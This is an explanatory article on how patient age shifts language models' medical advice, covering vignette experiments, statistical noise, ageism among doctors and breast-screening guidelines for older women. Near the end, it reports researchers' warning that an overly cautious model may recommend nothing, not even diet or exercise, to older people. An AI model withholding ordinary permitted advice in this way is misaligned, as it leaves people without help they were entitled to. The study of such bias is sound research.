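# Patient age and the treatment and care that language models recommend

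## How researchers test whether a patient's age changes a model's advice

To test whether a patient's age affects a language model's medical advice, researchers write one clinical case, change only the age, and compare the answers. Suppose a patient has colon cancer that has not spread, has no other illness, lives independently and wants treatment. If the patient is 45, a model might recommend surgery and then a discussion of chemotherapy. If the patient is 85, the same model might advise weighing the strain of an operation against the time the patient has left, and suggest palliative care, which relieves suffering at any stage of a serious illness and can be given alongside other treatment. The second answer may still be defensible, because many 85-year-olds do face more risk from an operation. Much of the difficulty in this research is deciding when such an answer is defensible.

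A vignette is a short description of a patient, and paired vignettes are two versions that differ in a single detail. The age gap is the difference between how often the model recommends something for the older version of the patient and how often it does for the younger one.

### Who asks, and why details matter

A language model is a computer program that produces text one word or word fragment at a time by estimating what is likely to follow the text so far. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, then train it further to answer questions usefully. ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on these models.

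Many people now ask language models medical questions. In June 2026, 34% of US adults used chatbots for at least one health purpose and 22% for information about treatments, according to Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026). The share was 17% among people aged 65 and over and 44% among those under 30. The health research organisation KFF found that 29% of Americans sought health information or advice from AI at least monthly, up from 17% in 2024, according to Good Morning America.

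Older patients may receive a model's advice more often through their doctors. The number of clinicians using OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers clinical questions, each month rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. A third of physicians' queries concerned treatment and management, according to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* Three of the study's co-authors work for OpenEvidence. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 72% of physicians had brought at least one AI application into their practice, but only 17% used one to assist with diagnosis.

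A model has only the text it is given, so small differences in that text can change its advice. In one experiment described in KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, two people told a chatbot about the same life-threatening condition. One mentioned "the worst headache I've ever had" and was told to go to an emergency department; the other left the phrase out and was told to take aspirin at home. That phrase carried medical information, but models also react to words that carry little or none. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote cases in a more emotional or hesitant tone, or changed or removed the patient's gender. Among cases where most physicians gave the same recommendation before and after the change, the physicians' accuracy barely moved, while accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and by 13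 for Qwen2.5-32B.

### Ageism, frailty and the sound use of age

Ageism means stereotypes, prejudice or discrimination based on a person's age. One form, protective ageism, is well meant but treats older people as frail, dependent or in need of help whatever their actual condition. Chronological age is the number of years since birth. Frailty is reduced physical reserve, which makes a person less able to recover from illness or treatment. It becomes more common with age, but a person can be frail at 60 or still robust at 85.

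*Fighting ageism* (Al-Dalakta, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an 87-year-old woman who arrived in intensive care on a breathing tube because a mass in her neck had closed her windpipe. The doctors were tempted to think that hospice care, which usually replaces treatment meant to prolong life, might be kindest. Her daughter told them that her mother had been living independently, cooking for herself and enjoying life. Once awake, the woman declined hospice. The cancer specialists suspected a lymphoma that often responds to drugs and offered chemotherapy at a reduced dose. The mass shrank, and a week later she was off the tube and out of hospital. Her age, together with how ill she was, gave the doctors a good reason to lower the dose but not to withhold the drugs.

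Age is harder to test than race because it can be a legitimate medical reason for different advice as well as a source of bias. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave models cases of the same broken leg in patients of different races, so any consistent difference in the painkillers recommended would have been suspect. A difference in advice for patients aged 45 and 85 may reflect kidney function, surgical risk or the time to benefit, meaning how long a patient must live after a test or treatment before it is likely to help. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reused an earlier team's decision scenarios but removed age, because the researchers could not separate legitimate from illegitimate discrimination.

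A less drastic remedy is to decide before testing which differences between patient groups would be clinically defensible, and in which direction. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded these in a register before running the tests in *Instability Floors*. This stops researchers from explaining away an inconvenient gap afterwards, although the register itself could be wrong.

### The experiment, step by step

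The researcher first writes a case that is plausible at every age being tested. The scenarios behind the *Self-Blinding* study varied age from 20 to 100, which produced a 100-year-old of "great potential" applying to join the military. In a medical case, details such as small children or a recent retirement would not fit both a 45-year-old and an 85-year-old. The case should also describe the patient's health and daily functioning. Otherwise the model may infer them from age, and the researcher cannot tell a reaction to age from a guess about frailty. The direct age effect is the part of the age gap that remains when health, frailty, function and the patient's wishes are stated and equal.

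Next the researcher changes the age and nothing else. Young and Matthews used this method for race and sex, running each case in eight versions, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, and keeping every other word of the prompt fixed. Age studies may use two ages or a series such as 45, 65 and 85. A series can show whether the advice changes gradually or abruptly at some threshold.

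Researchers then send the model the same prompt many times, because most models choose each next word partly by chance and can give different recommendations to the same question. To measure how often this happens, Bellibatlu and colleagues ran each of sixteen vignettes ten times, unchanged, through a clinical agent, a program that takes a patient through triage, tests and prescribing in turn. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model, two runs of the same case disagreed on a decision 8.7% of the time. Across six models, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. This rate is called the noise floor, and a researcher who asks each question only once cannot tell how much of a difference between patients is due to chance. Setting the model to always pick the most likely word removed the disagreement in three of the four models the researchers ran on their own computer, but not in a model they reached over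 the internet.

A model may also react to any change in wording, which repetition alone does not reveal. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 exam-style vignettes, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they only paraphrased a sentence, it changed its answer in 14.1%. Without the paraphrase test, the 14.9% would have looked like evidence of gender bias. An age study can use the same control by rewording a neutral sentence and checking that changing the age affects the advice more than the rewording does.

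Researchers then code the answers as data. Some questions need only a yes or no, such as whether the model recommended the operation. For longer answers, researchers record which topics come up, such as side effects or independence at home, or ask clinicians to grade the advice for quality and safety. Loose definitions make these measurements less precise. In the agent study, the decision to escalate to intensive care differed between identical runs only 2.2% of the time, while the decision whether to show "caution" about a controlled drug differed 17.9% of the time. The prompt did not define "caution", so part of that instability may have come from the vague question.

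### A small age gap, worked through

The last step is to compare rates. Say a researcher asks about the colon cancer patient 100 times at each age, and the model recommends surgery in 84 answers for the 45-year-old and 72 for the 85-year-old. The age gap is 12 percentage points. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√(0.84 × 0.16 / 100 + 0.72 × 0.28 / 100) ≈ 0.058, or 5.8 points.

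A 95% confidence interval runs about two standard errors (1.96) either way. The same rates would give a very different impression with fewer or more answers:

| Answers per age | Age gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12 points | −4.1 to 28.1 |
| 100 | 12 points | 0.6 to 23.4 |
| 400 | 12 points | 6.3 to 17.7 |

With 50 answers per age, the data are compatible with no gap between ages and also with a very large one. Young and Matthews found no reliable racial difference in opioid decisions, but they acknowledged that in the first of their two studies they could not rule out differences of about 20 points.

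A study needs many separate cases to support general conclusions, however often it repeats each one. Four hundred answers about one colon cancer patient give a precise result for that patient but little evidence about hip fractures or heart failure. When Bellibatlu and colleagues increased the number of vignettes from four to sixteen, the noise floor fell from 13.6% to 8.7%, and the ranking of the decisions changed.

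Many studies report a flip rate instead, the share of pairs in which the recommendation changes when the patient does. It can hide a real gap. For a yes-or-no decision, Bellibatlu and colleagues show that

expected flip rate = average noise floor of the two versions + (difference between the two rates)².

In the example, two answers about the 45-year-old disagree 26.9% of the time by chance alone, and two about the 85-year-old disagree 40.3% of the time, an average of 33.6%. The 12-point gap between the ages adds only 0.12², or 1.4 points, so the flip rate is 35.0%, which looks like noise. The gap is easier to see in the direction of the flips. In 23.5% of pairs, the model recommends surgery only for the younger patient, and in 11.5%, only for the older one. An age study should therefore report both how many answers changed and in which direction.

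Results are also specific to the models tested. In the pain study, the same reference patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers, depending on the model and its settings. A study showing that age did or didn't change a 2023 chatbot's advice is therefore weak evidence about a 2026 chatbot.

### What can change, and what counts as an error

Age experiments measure how soon a model recommends that the patient be seen and how intensive the recommended treatment is (surgery or none, a full or a reduced dose, intensive care or an ordinary ward). Researchers also count referrals to specialists and look for palliative framing, where the answer presents comfort as the main aim. They also look for subtler assumptions about quality of life. For example, a model might write that an older patient will value independence over a longer life when nothing in the case suggests it.

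A model can undertreat patients, so that they miss care that would have helped, or overtreat them, recommending care whose burden outweighs its benefit. A difference in advice between ages doesn't show which error occurred or which patients it affected. Gourabathina and colleagues counted missed and unnecessary care separately, and found that most of the five models they tested recommended unneeded care more often than physicians did. If a model generally overtreats, treating 85-year-olds less often could be the better answer, and its advice to 45-year-olds could be the mistake. To find out which advice is wrong, researchers need an outside standard, such as a guideline or a panel of clinicians, as well as the comparison between ages.

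### Where an age gap could come from

Explanations of age gaps are mostly conjecture because outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data. Clinical notes and case reports are an obvious possible source, since doctors' decisions can vary with a patient's age and a model could learn that pattern from the records. Everyday writing may also contribute. Dewan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Age-Bias and Stereotypes of Aging in LLMs*, asked GPT-3.5, by then an old model, questions that the text didn't give enough information to answer, such as which of two men, one of school age and one older, had trouble remembering things. The model often chose the older person, and its answers to all 14 questions about hearing and mobility reflected a stereotype of physical decline in old age.

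The wording of a patient's notes can also change a model's advice directly, rather than through the training data. In *Artificial Intolerance* (2026), all nine models shifted towards less intensive treatment when researchers added stigmatising language to the notes. A doctor's low expectations of an older patient might have a similar effect if they show in the notes, though the experiment did not test this.

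The underrepresentation of older people in medical research is better documented. People aged 75 and over made up only 8.3% of participants in US National Cancer Institute trials of four common cancers between 1996 and 2002. Al-Dalakta and colleagues cite this figure to explain why most guideline-based care is based on evidence from younger patients. The gap persisted in the 2010 to 2024 trials covered by *Quality of Outcome Reporting for Older Subgroups in FDA Registration Gastroesophageal Cancer*, where the mean age of participants ranged from 57.6 to 63.3, while the mean age at diagnosis is 72. Some of this is deliberate, as nearly half of the trials in *Eligibility criteria in phase 3 randomized controlled trials in gastric cancer* had an upper age limit, most often 75. In UK clinical research as a whole, people over 85 were about 3% of recruits, according to *Inclusion of older adults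 in UK clinical research*.

However, the shortage is uneven. *Evidence on SGLT2 Inhibitors' Efficacy in Older and Frail Patients*, a review of a class of diabetes and heart drugs, reports that people aged 75 and over made up 6% and 9% of participants in two early trials, but more than 40% in two later heart failure trials. It is also unclear how missing evidence would affect a model's recommendations. The model might recommend a treatment less because there are few reports of older patients doing well on it, or recommend it too often because it applies results from 60-year-olds to 85-year-olds.

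Two studies of older models are evidence against a simple link between how much has been written about an age group and how good the advice is. *Assessing Large Language Model Performance Related to Aging in Genetic Conditions* found no obvious difference between children and adults in how well Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 performed, although the researchers had expected better results for children because more has been written about genetic disease in childhood. In *Benchmarking large language models for personalized, biomarker-based health intervention recommendations*, GPT-4o was most accurate for the oldest group, scoring 0.78 against 0.67 for the youngest. But the groups had different diseases, and the older people's were more common, so that result may have more to do with heart and joint disease than with age.

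## Doctors given the same case at different ages

Researchers gave doctors paired vignettes long before language models could answer medical questions. The results are relevant to models because researchers often judge a model's advice against doctors' decisions, and a model may also learn from those decisions.

### A depressed patient aged 39 or 81

In *A Randomised Controlled Experimental Study on the Influence of Patient Age*, Linden and Kurtz (2010) gave 121 general practitioners written cases of two women who met all the criteria for major depression. One woman was widowed, had rheumatism and felt she was a burden to everybody. The other was divorced and took medicine for high blood pressure. A computer chose at random which case came first and whether each woman was 39 or 81. The doctors then rated how likely several diagnoses were and how strongly they would recommend several treatments,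 from 1 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Average rating | Aged 39 | Aged 81 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 4.69 | 4.50 | 0.14 |
| Dementia | 1.99 | 3.63 | < 0.001 |
| Anxiety disorder | 2.99 | 2.74 | 0.03 |
| Physical illness | 2.40 | 3.40 | 0.055 |
| Supportive counselling | 3.80 | 4.22 | 0.003 |
| Referral to a psychiatrist | 3.84 | 3.16 | < 0.001 |
| Inpatient care | 2.23 | 1.99 | 0.053 |
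| Psychiatric drugs | 4.26 | 4.02 | 0.04 |
| Psychotherapy | 4.79 | 3.01 | < 0.001 |

The doctors thought depression about equally likely at both ages, but they rated the overall need for treatment higher for the younger woman (5.52) than for the older one (4.36). Their ratings differed most for psychotherapy and hardly at all for drugs. The paper's abstract reports a significant difference in how likely the doctors thought depression was, but the ratings do not support one.

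It was sound medicine to suspect dementia more in the older woman, since both women had trouble with memory and concentration and dementia is far more common at 81 than at 39. The treatment ratings are harder to defend because, as Linden and Kurtz note, treatment for depression works as well in older people as in younger ones. Perhaps the doctors doubted that psychotherapy would help someone who might have dementia. But they were also less inclined to send the older woman to a psychiatrist, even though an uncertain diagnosis is usually a reason to ask a specialist. They took longer over every diagnostic question about her, most of all the one about dementia, so they did not simply dismiss her.

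The cases do not suit both ages equally well. A 39-year-old who lost her husband five years ago, has difficulty moving and has stopped visiting her daughter is possible but unusual. The cases also left out how robust the women were and which treatment they wanted, so the ratings show a difference between the ages but not a direct effect of age. The doctors also could not examine the women or ask questions, as they would in practice.

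A newer study of late-life depression does not test this result because it did not vary the patient's age. Stolz, Pluies and colleagues (2026), in *Is ageism among prescribers an influential factor in the management of depression*, asked 57 general practitioners and geriatricians in Switzerland and France about one 82-year-old widow with mild or moderate depression. They also measured each doctor's view of older people with a questionnaire that used pairs of opposite adjectives, such as active and passive. More doctors supported psychotherapy (55%) than antidepressants (28%). The doctors who favoured psychotherapy held more negative views of ageing than those who opposed it, by about 11 points on a scale from 26 to 182 (95% confidence interval 1 to 20). Support for antidepressants was not clearly linked to these views.

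This seems to be the reverse of the 2010 finding that doctors recommended psychotherapy less for the older patient, but the two results could fit together. Stolz and colleagues suggest that doctors with a low opinion of old age may see psychotherapy as emotional support, or as safer than drugs for someone fragile, which would be a form of protective ageism. The 2010 questionnaire listed supportive counselling separately, and the doctors did prefer it for the older woman. But nobody asked the doctors in the newer study for their reasons, and those with no opinion on psychotherapy had the most negative views of old age.

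The 2026 questionnaire did not include a younger patient, and the one in Swiss research that Stolz and colleagues cite is not directly comparable. In that research, 11% of general practitioners recommended antidepressants and 40% psychotherapy for a 42-year-old woman, which would mean that doctors treat the older patient more readily. However, the younger woman's depression was mild, and 76% of the doctors recommended watchful waiting, an option that the 2026 questionnaire did not offer.

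### Treatment that drops at 80

Vignettes record what doctors say they would do, while treatment records show what they did. But older patients in those records differ from younger ones in health as well as age. Researchers can get around this by comparing patients just before and just after a round birthday, such as their 80th. Kidney function, strength and the risk of complications change gradually, so they can't explain a sudden drop in treatment between 79 and 80. Researchers attribute such drops to left-digit bias, the tendency that makes $4.99 seem much cheaper than $5.00.

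*Behavioral Heuristics in Coronary-Artery Bypass Graft Surgery* (Olenski, Zimerman and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to people on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, who were admitted to hospital with a heart attack between 2006 and 2012. Surgeons performed a bypass on 7.0% of those admitted in the two weeks before their 80th birthday and 5.3% of those admitted in the two weeks after it, a difference of 1.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.7). The rate did not drop in this way at the birthdays from 77 to 79 or from 81 to 83, and clinical guidelines gave no reason for a drop at 80. The patients were at most four weeks apart in age, so a difference in frailty is an unlikely explanation.

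Deaths within 30 days were also higher after the birthday, at 19.8% against 17.7%. Operations fell by 1.7 percentage points and deaths rose by 2.1, so even if every missing operation had led to a death, the fall in operations could not explain the whole rise. The rest would need another cause, such as chance or differences in other care.

The evidence for cancer is weaker. Luo, Ozed-Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Age-Based Left-Digit Bias in the Treatment of Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma*, studied 5,304 US patients aged 79 or 80 with stage I or II pancreatic cancer. Of the 79-year-olds, 50.3% received chemotherapy, compared with 45.1% of the 80-year-olds. Rates of surgery and radiotherapy did not differ significantly. To separate a sudden change at 80 from an ordinary decline with age, the researchers fitted one trend to patients under 80 and another to those aged 80 and over, then measured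 the gap between them at 80. The chemotherapy rate fell by 4.7 percentage points there, and they found no significant sudden change at 60 or 70.

The jump at 80 was highly significant with straight trend lines (p < 0.001), but not significant with a method that assumes less about the shape of the trend (p = 0.09). The pattern across neighbouring ages is also unclear. The share of patients who had no treatment was 35% at 78, 37% at 79, 41% at 80 and 43% at 81, so it rose about twice as much at 80 as at 79 or 81. But the share who had chemotherapy without surgery was 30%, 32%, 30% and 29% at the same ages, so 79 looks like the exception.

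Patients refusing chemotherapy may explain part of the drop. Refusals rose from 14% at age 79 to 18% at age 80. They could account for most of the drop if those are percentages of all patients, or about half if they are percentages of only the patients who went without chemotherapy. Luo and colleagues conclude that refusals do not fully explain the drop. Their data included other illnesses but not frailty. That omission matters less here than in most studies, because frailty would have to change abruptly at 80 to cause the drop.

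Other researchers have reported similar drops in gallbladder surgery and in decisions about donated kidneys, but the pattern is not universal. Suzuki, Mizuno and colleagues (2024), in *Left-digit bias in out-hospital cardiac arrest*, examined 384,200 cardiac arrests in Japan that a family member had witnessed. They found no jump at 60, 70, 80 or 90 in the resuscitation that relatives, paramedics or doctors attempted. People have seconds to decide during a cardiac arrest but hours or days before surgery, and Japanese paramedics do not generally stop resuscitation before they reach a hospital, so opinions about age have less influence on treatment. A smooth curve does not rule out ageism, because a bias that grew steadily with age would leave no jump. The same limit applies when researchers use this test on models.

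### Intensive care after 80

*Age and grit in prioritising intensive care* (Svantesson, Jarl and colleagues, 2025) draws on the records of 329 patients aged 65 and over who had COVID-19 in Sweden, and on recordings of doctors discussing 34 patients. Intensive care admitted 19% of the patients aged 65 to 79 but only 2% (two of 123) of those aged 80 and over. Frail patients were also less likely to be admitted, but in an analysis of age and frailty together, only being 80 or over was significantly associated with not being admitted.

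That analysis did not measure how severe each patient's COVID-19 was or what the patient wanted, and some patients had told their doctors that they did not want a ventilator. It also counted everyone who stayed out of intensive care, including people who may never have needed it. Among the 213 patients with a clear decision in their records, doctors approved intensive care for 68% of the less frail patients and 11% of the frailer ones, and both frailty and age remained significant when analysed together. A shortage of beds is an unlikely explanation, since the county expanded intensive care from 14 beds to 38 and the head of the department said afterwards that there had been no need to ration them.

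The doctors openly gave high age as a reason against intensive care in the records of 47 patients, often only in a phrase such as "considering age". In discussion, they treated 70 as acceptable and over 80 as too old, and some considered death at 90 natural.

Svantesson and colleagues defend this. They point out that patients over 80 die more often in intensive care and recover poorly from it, and that the treatment itself causes suffering which patients and the public underestimate. They also argue from fairness that older people have already had a larger share of life, and they call for a national policy of palliative care for very old patients. But under the principle of human dignity in Swedish law, chronological age in itself should not set priorities. The medical part of their case also rests on averages. Age and frailty were only moderately correlated among their own patients (0.45,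 where 1 would be a perfect match), so a rule based on age would be wrong for many individuals.

Doctors had been inclined towards hospice for the 87-year-old at the Cleveland Clinic, and Al-Dalakta and colleagues write that they expected the cancer specialists to rule out treatment because of her age. She refused a tracheostomy, a breathing opening in the neck, because she feared depending on it for a long time, but she agreed to stay on the breathing tube if the doctors treated the tumour. The reduced-dose chemotherapy that got her out of hospital was developed for patients aged 80 and over, who suffer more from the side effects of the full dose. One success that doctors chose to publish cannot show how often such patients do well, but it does show that a decision based on her age alone would have denied her a treatment that helped her.

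### What this means for language models

A model whose recommendations match doctors' may still be ageist. If a model had rated the two women with depression exactly as the 121 doctors did, it would have received a perfect score for agreement while recommending psychotherapy much less strongly for the 81-year-old than for the 39-year-old. A model that departs from doctors' usual practice with older patients is therefore not necessarily wrong.

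A model could come to agree with doctors simply by copying them. Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, sets out the problem in terms of policies, meaning rules that give the probability of each treatment for each kind of patient. Training a model to imitate medical notes amounts to searching for the policy π that is closest to π₀, the policy the doctors followed:

π̂ = arg min KL(π, π₀)

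Here KL is a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A patient needs something else, the policy with the best expected result:

π* = arg max E[U]

The formula for imitation does not include U, which stands for how good the outcome is for the patient. If doctors give chemotherapy to 50.3% of patients at 79 and 45.1% at 80, a model that imitates them perfectly will reproduce those rates, whether or not the difference harms anyone. Developers also train chatbots on which answers people prefer, but Weisenthal notes that a satisfying answer is not the same as a good outcome. Training on outcomes would require either experiments on patients or assumptions about past treatment decisions that the data alone cannot confirm.

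Medical records may also give a lopsided account of doctors' reasoning. In the Swedish hospitals, doctors wrote down a reason for 88% of decisions against intensive care but for 31% of decisions in favour. Most arguments for admission came up in conversation. Training a model on such notes would expose it to many explanations of why an old patient should not have intensive care and few of why one should, though the Swedish study did not test any models.

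Some experimental evidence suggests that training text can change how a model responds to age. In *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025) trained nine small models using three designs and three collections of text. One collection was medical literature and guidelines, and the other two were general text, mostly from the web. The researchers gave the models cases of patients in pain, with and without the patient's age group, and measured how the probability of each painkiller changed. For elderly patients, the models trained on medical text became less likely to prescribe opioids, while those trained on general text tended to become more likely to prescribe pain relief.

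Because each design was trained on all three collections, the training text is the most likely cause of the difference. But the medical collection contained no patient records, and the models had under 180 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while typical models have billions. Maslenkova and colleagues expect some of these reactions to weaken in larger models. They also compared each prescription with the one given when no age was stated, not with what the patient needed, so the lower opioid rate could reflect undertreatment or reasonable caution.

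A model might also amplify patterns in the records it was trained on. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) examined a 2019 model trained on hospital notes and traced most of its demographic bias to amplification inside the model rather than to the notes. If the same is true for age, correcting the records would remove only part of the bias.

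With newer models, the stated age may matter less than how a doctor describes the patient. In *Artificial Intolerance*, stigmatising language affected treatment decisions more than changes to the patient's name, age, gender, race or sexual orientation did. A test that changes only the patient's age could therefore miss bias caused by the wording of real notes.

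## Breast screening after 74: advice that should depend on age

A language model should give an 80-year-old woman different advice about breast screening than it gives a 50-year-old. Screening uses mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, to look for cancer in women without symptoms. Breast cancer is common at 80, but an 80-year-old has less time to benefit from finding it early, and the evidence that she would benefit is much weaker.

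### Why the guidelines part ways at 75

The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) is an independent panel that makes recommendations on preventive care. Its *Breast Cancer* (2024) recommends a mammogram every two years for women aged 40 through 74 at average risk. For women aged 75 and over, the panel found too little evidence to weigh the benefits of screening against its harms, and it leaves the decision to the doctor's judgment. Readers can easily mistake this for advice to stop screening. In 2015, more than half of US women aged 75 and over reported having a mammogram in the past two years.

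The recommendation ends at 74 because no randomised trial of breast screening enrolled women of 75 or older. Among women in their sixties, screening cut deaths from breast cancer by about a third. At 70 to 74 the estimated reduction was a fifth, but this was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 49% fewer deaths to 28% more. Breast cancer remains common after 75. Each year it affects 468 in 100,000 women aged 70 to 74, 453 of those aged 75 to 79 and 410 of those aged 80 to 84.

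Without trials, the panel had two main substitutes, which conflicted. Six teams used computer models of screening and estimated that continuing to 79 would prevent 0.8 more breast cancer deaths per 1,000 women than stopping at 74. García-Albéniz and colleagues (2020) instead used the insurance records of about a million women to imitate a trial in which some stopped at 70 and others had a mammogram every year. According to USPSTF, continuing from 70 to 74 was associated with a 22% lower risk of dying of breast cancer, but continuing between 75 and 84 made no difference. Over eight years, 5.8% of the women aged 75 to 84 who continued were diagnosed with breast cancer, against 3.9% of those who stopped, a difference of 19 diagnoses per 1,000 women. Some of those cancers may have been overdiagnosed, meaning that they would not have caused trouble before the woman died of something else.

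Other observational studies look more favourable to screening. *Health benefits and harms of mammography screening in older women (75+ years)*, a systematic review, includes two in which women whose breast cancer was found by screening died of it at most half as often as other patients. But this kind of comparison makes screening look better than it is. Mammograms find slow-growing tumours more easily than fast-growing ones, and an earlier diagnosis makes survival look longer even if the woman dies on the same day she would have died without it.

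### Two women of 80

The case for taking life expectancy into account is that mammograms can find a tumour years before it would have killed, so the benefit of screening takes years to appear. In *Time lag to benefit after screening for breast and colorectal cancer*, Lee, Boscardin and colleagues (2013) measured this delay by pooling five large mammography trials. It took 3 years to prevent one breast cancer death for every 5,000 women screened, and 10.7 years to prevent one for every 1,000, according to Health Imaging's *Mammo harms outweigh benefits for women w/ short life expectancy*.

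The harms can start with the first mammogram. An editorial described by Diagnostic Imaging estimated that screening 1,000 women aged 75 and over with a normal life expectancy would probably prevent one breast cancer death and produce up to 96 false positives, which are results that suggest cancer when there is none. A false positive can lead to weeks of worry, further scans and a biopsy.

Suppose, for illustration, that two women are both 80. One has no serious illness, walks every day and can expect to live another 12 years. The other has severe heart failure and failing kidneys and can expect another 4. The healthy woman will probably live past the 10.7-year mark, so her chance of avoiding a breast cancer death is around 1 in 1,000 or a little better. For the ill woman, a straight line between the two published points gives

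0.2 + (4 − 3) / (10.7 − 3) × 0.8 ≈ 0.3 deaths prevented per 1,000 women,

or about 1 in 3,300. She faces much the same risk of a false alarm, and if the mammogram does find a cancer, her heart and kidneys will make treatment more dangerous.

These figures are rough. Life expectancy is an average, so some women in the second group will live for ten years, and the delay comes from trials of women under 75. But they show how much health can matter when age is the same. The main US guidelines, as they stood in April 2024, treat the two women as follows:

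| Organisation | Rule for older women | Healthy woman of 80 | Ill woman of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| USPSTF | Insufficient evidence from 75 | Doctor's judgment | Doctor's judgment |
| American Cancer Society | Continue while in good health with at least 10 years to live | Continue | Stop |
| American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists | After 75, decide together in light of health and longevity | Decide together, leaning towards screening | Decide together, leaning against |
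| American College of Radiology and Society of Breast Imaging | Every year with no upper age limit, unless severe illness limits life expectancy | Continue every year | Stop |

A model that advised every woman of 80 to stop screening would be wrong about the healthy woman under two of these guidelines, and would close a discussion that the other two leave open. Advising them all to continue would be wrong for the ill woman. The problem also arises below 75, because a woman of 70 with the same heart and kidney disease is within the age range for routine screening but may not live long enough to benefit.

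Even a good estimate of life expectancy does not settle whether a woman should be screened. Walter (2014), in a *JAMA* review, argues that for women who can expect to live more than 5 to 10 years, whether the benefits outweigh the harms is a value judgment. *Should older adults, with fewer years to live, keep getting cancer screenings?*, by Gavin, reports a University of Michigan poll in which 62% of people aged 50 to 80 said that guidelines on when to stop screening should not depend on how long a person might have left. A model could therefore apply the evidence correctly and still offend the ill woman, especially if it told her how long she was likely to live without asking whether she wanted to know.

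### ChatGPT's advice for women of 75 and over

In *Evaluating ChatGPT’s Accuracy in Providing Screening Mammography Recommendations among Older Women*, Braithwaite, Karanth and colleagues (2024) wrote 12 questions and 4 vignettes about breast screening and prevention at 75 and over, and put each to ChatGPT three times. A panel of experts in breast screening and ageing considered whether the content was sound and whether it stayed the same across the three answers. The panel graded each set of answers, by majority, as appropriate, inappropriate or unreliable.

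| Grade | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 11 | 65% |
| Inappropriate | 3 | 18% |
| Unreliable | 2 | 12% |
| No consensus | 1 | 6% |

The grades add up to 17, although 12 questions and 4 vignettes make 16. With so few items, the share of appropriate answers is imprecise (95% confidence interval about 41% to 83%). The researchers posted these results in January 2024, so they describe a chatbot that is now nearly three years old.

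ChatGPT did better in a similar test of general questions about breast cancer, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI tool ChatGPT shows great promise in breast imaging*. Three breast radiologists graded 22 of 25 sets of answers (88%) as appropriate. They rejected one set because it gave outdated advice on timing a mammogram around a COVID-19 vaccination, and found two others unreliable because the answers differed in content. The two studies used different questions and different graders, so comparing them doesn't show that ChatGPT was worse at advising older women. Even if the questions and graders had matched, the gap of 23 percentage points would have a confidence interval from about −3 to 49, which includes zero.

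The grades can't be used to tell whether the answers were ageist either, because Braithwaite and colleagues asked only about older women. An inappropriate answer could have discouraged a healthy woman from screening or encouraged a dying one, and both mistakes would have counted the same. The item on which the experts could not agree also suggests that, where guidelines conflict, a grade depends partly on who is on the panel.

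### Other advice that changes with age

Several studies have tested models on other medical tasks in which the right answer depends on age. *Assessing Large Language Model Performance Related to Aging in Genetic Conditions* found that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 described children and adults with genetic conditions about equally well. The researchers asked the models to describe a child and an adult with each of 282 conditions, and clinicians graded the descriptions. The finding is based mainly on the 236 conditions that can affect both age groups.

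The models did worse on the other 46 conditions, which occur almost entirely in childhood or almost entirely in adulthood. When asked for a patient of the wrong age, they usually described one, such as a 10-year-old with ALS, a fatal nerve disease of adults. In one case, GPT-3.5 responded that a child could not have ALS. The children described with adult diseases were 8 to 11 years old on average, while those with childhood diseases were 1 to 3. The models had evidently learned when each disease tends to appear, but they still followed instructions that made no medical sense.

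The models did worse at treatment than at description. The researchers asked Llama 2 for treatment plans for 53 conditions whose management changes with age. Only 34% of its plans for children and 26% of those for adults were both correct and complete, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They then gave GPT-3.5 ten of the conditions that Llama 2 had handled badly. GPT-3.5 succeeded with 70% of the plans for children and 40% of those for adults, but ten conditions are too few to establish an age gap.

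*Benchmarking large language models for personalized, biomarker-based health intervention recommendations* (2025) seems at first to show the reverse, with better advice for older people. The researchers invented 25 people who wanted to live longer and were considering fasting, eating less, exercise, or supplements and drugs such as rapamycin. Each profile gave test results and ended with a yes-or-no question about going ahead. They varied the wording and instructions to turn the 25 profiles into 1,000 test cases. They tested most of the models in February and March 2025, and GPT-4o mini graded the answers against doctor-approved notes.

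All seven models did best with people over 60, and GPT-4o's lowest score, 0.63, was for those aged 40 to 60. This may be largely because the older group had more common diseases, while several of the younger profiles pointed to rarer hormonal disorders. The researchers did not test this by changing only the age in a profile.

The right answers also differed between the groups. For four of the seven people over 60, the proposed treatment was unsafe because of an age-related disease. A model that discouraged everyone over 60 would have given the right yes-or-no answer in at least four of the seven cases. The yes-or-no answer was only one of five things graded, which also included completeness and safety, so it cannot explain the whole result. But a model could score well for older people and still show protective ageism. The researchers warn that an overly cautious model may recommend nothing,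 not even diet or exercise, which may not help the person asking.

### A vaccine with two age limits

Advice on the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical and several other cancers, has clearer age limits. The vaccine works best if given before exposure to the virus. US guidelines recommend it routinely at age 11 or 12, with catch-up vaccination through 26 for both sexes. Since 2019, they have advised people aged 27 to 45 to decide with their doctor whether to get it, as *Testing an HPV Vaccine Decision Aid for 27- to 45-Year-Old Adults* explains.

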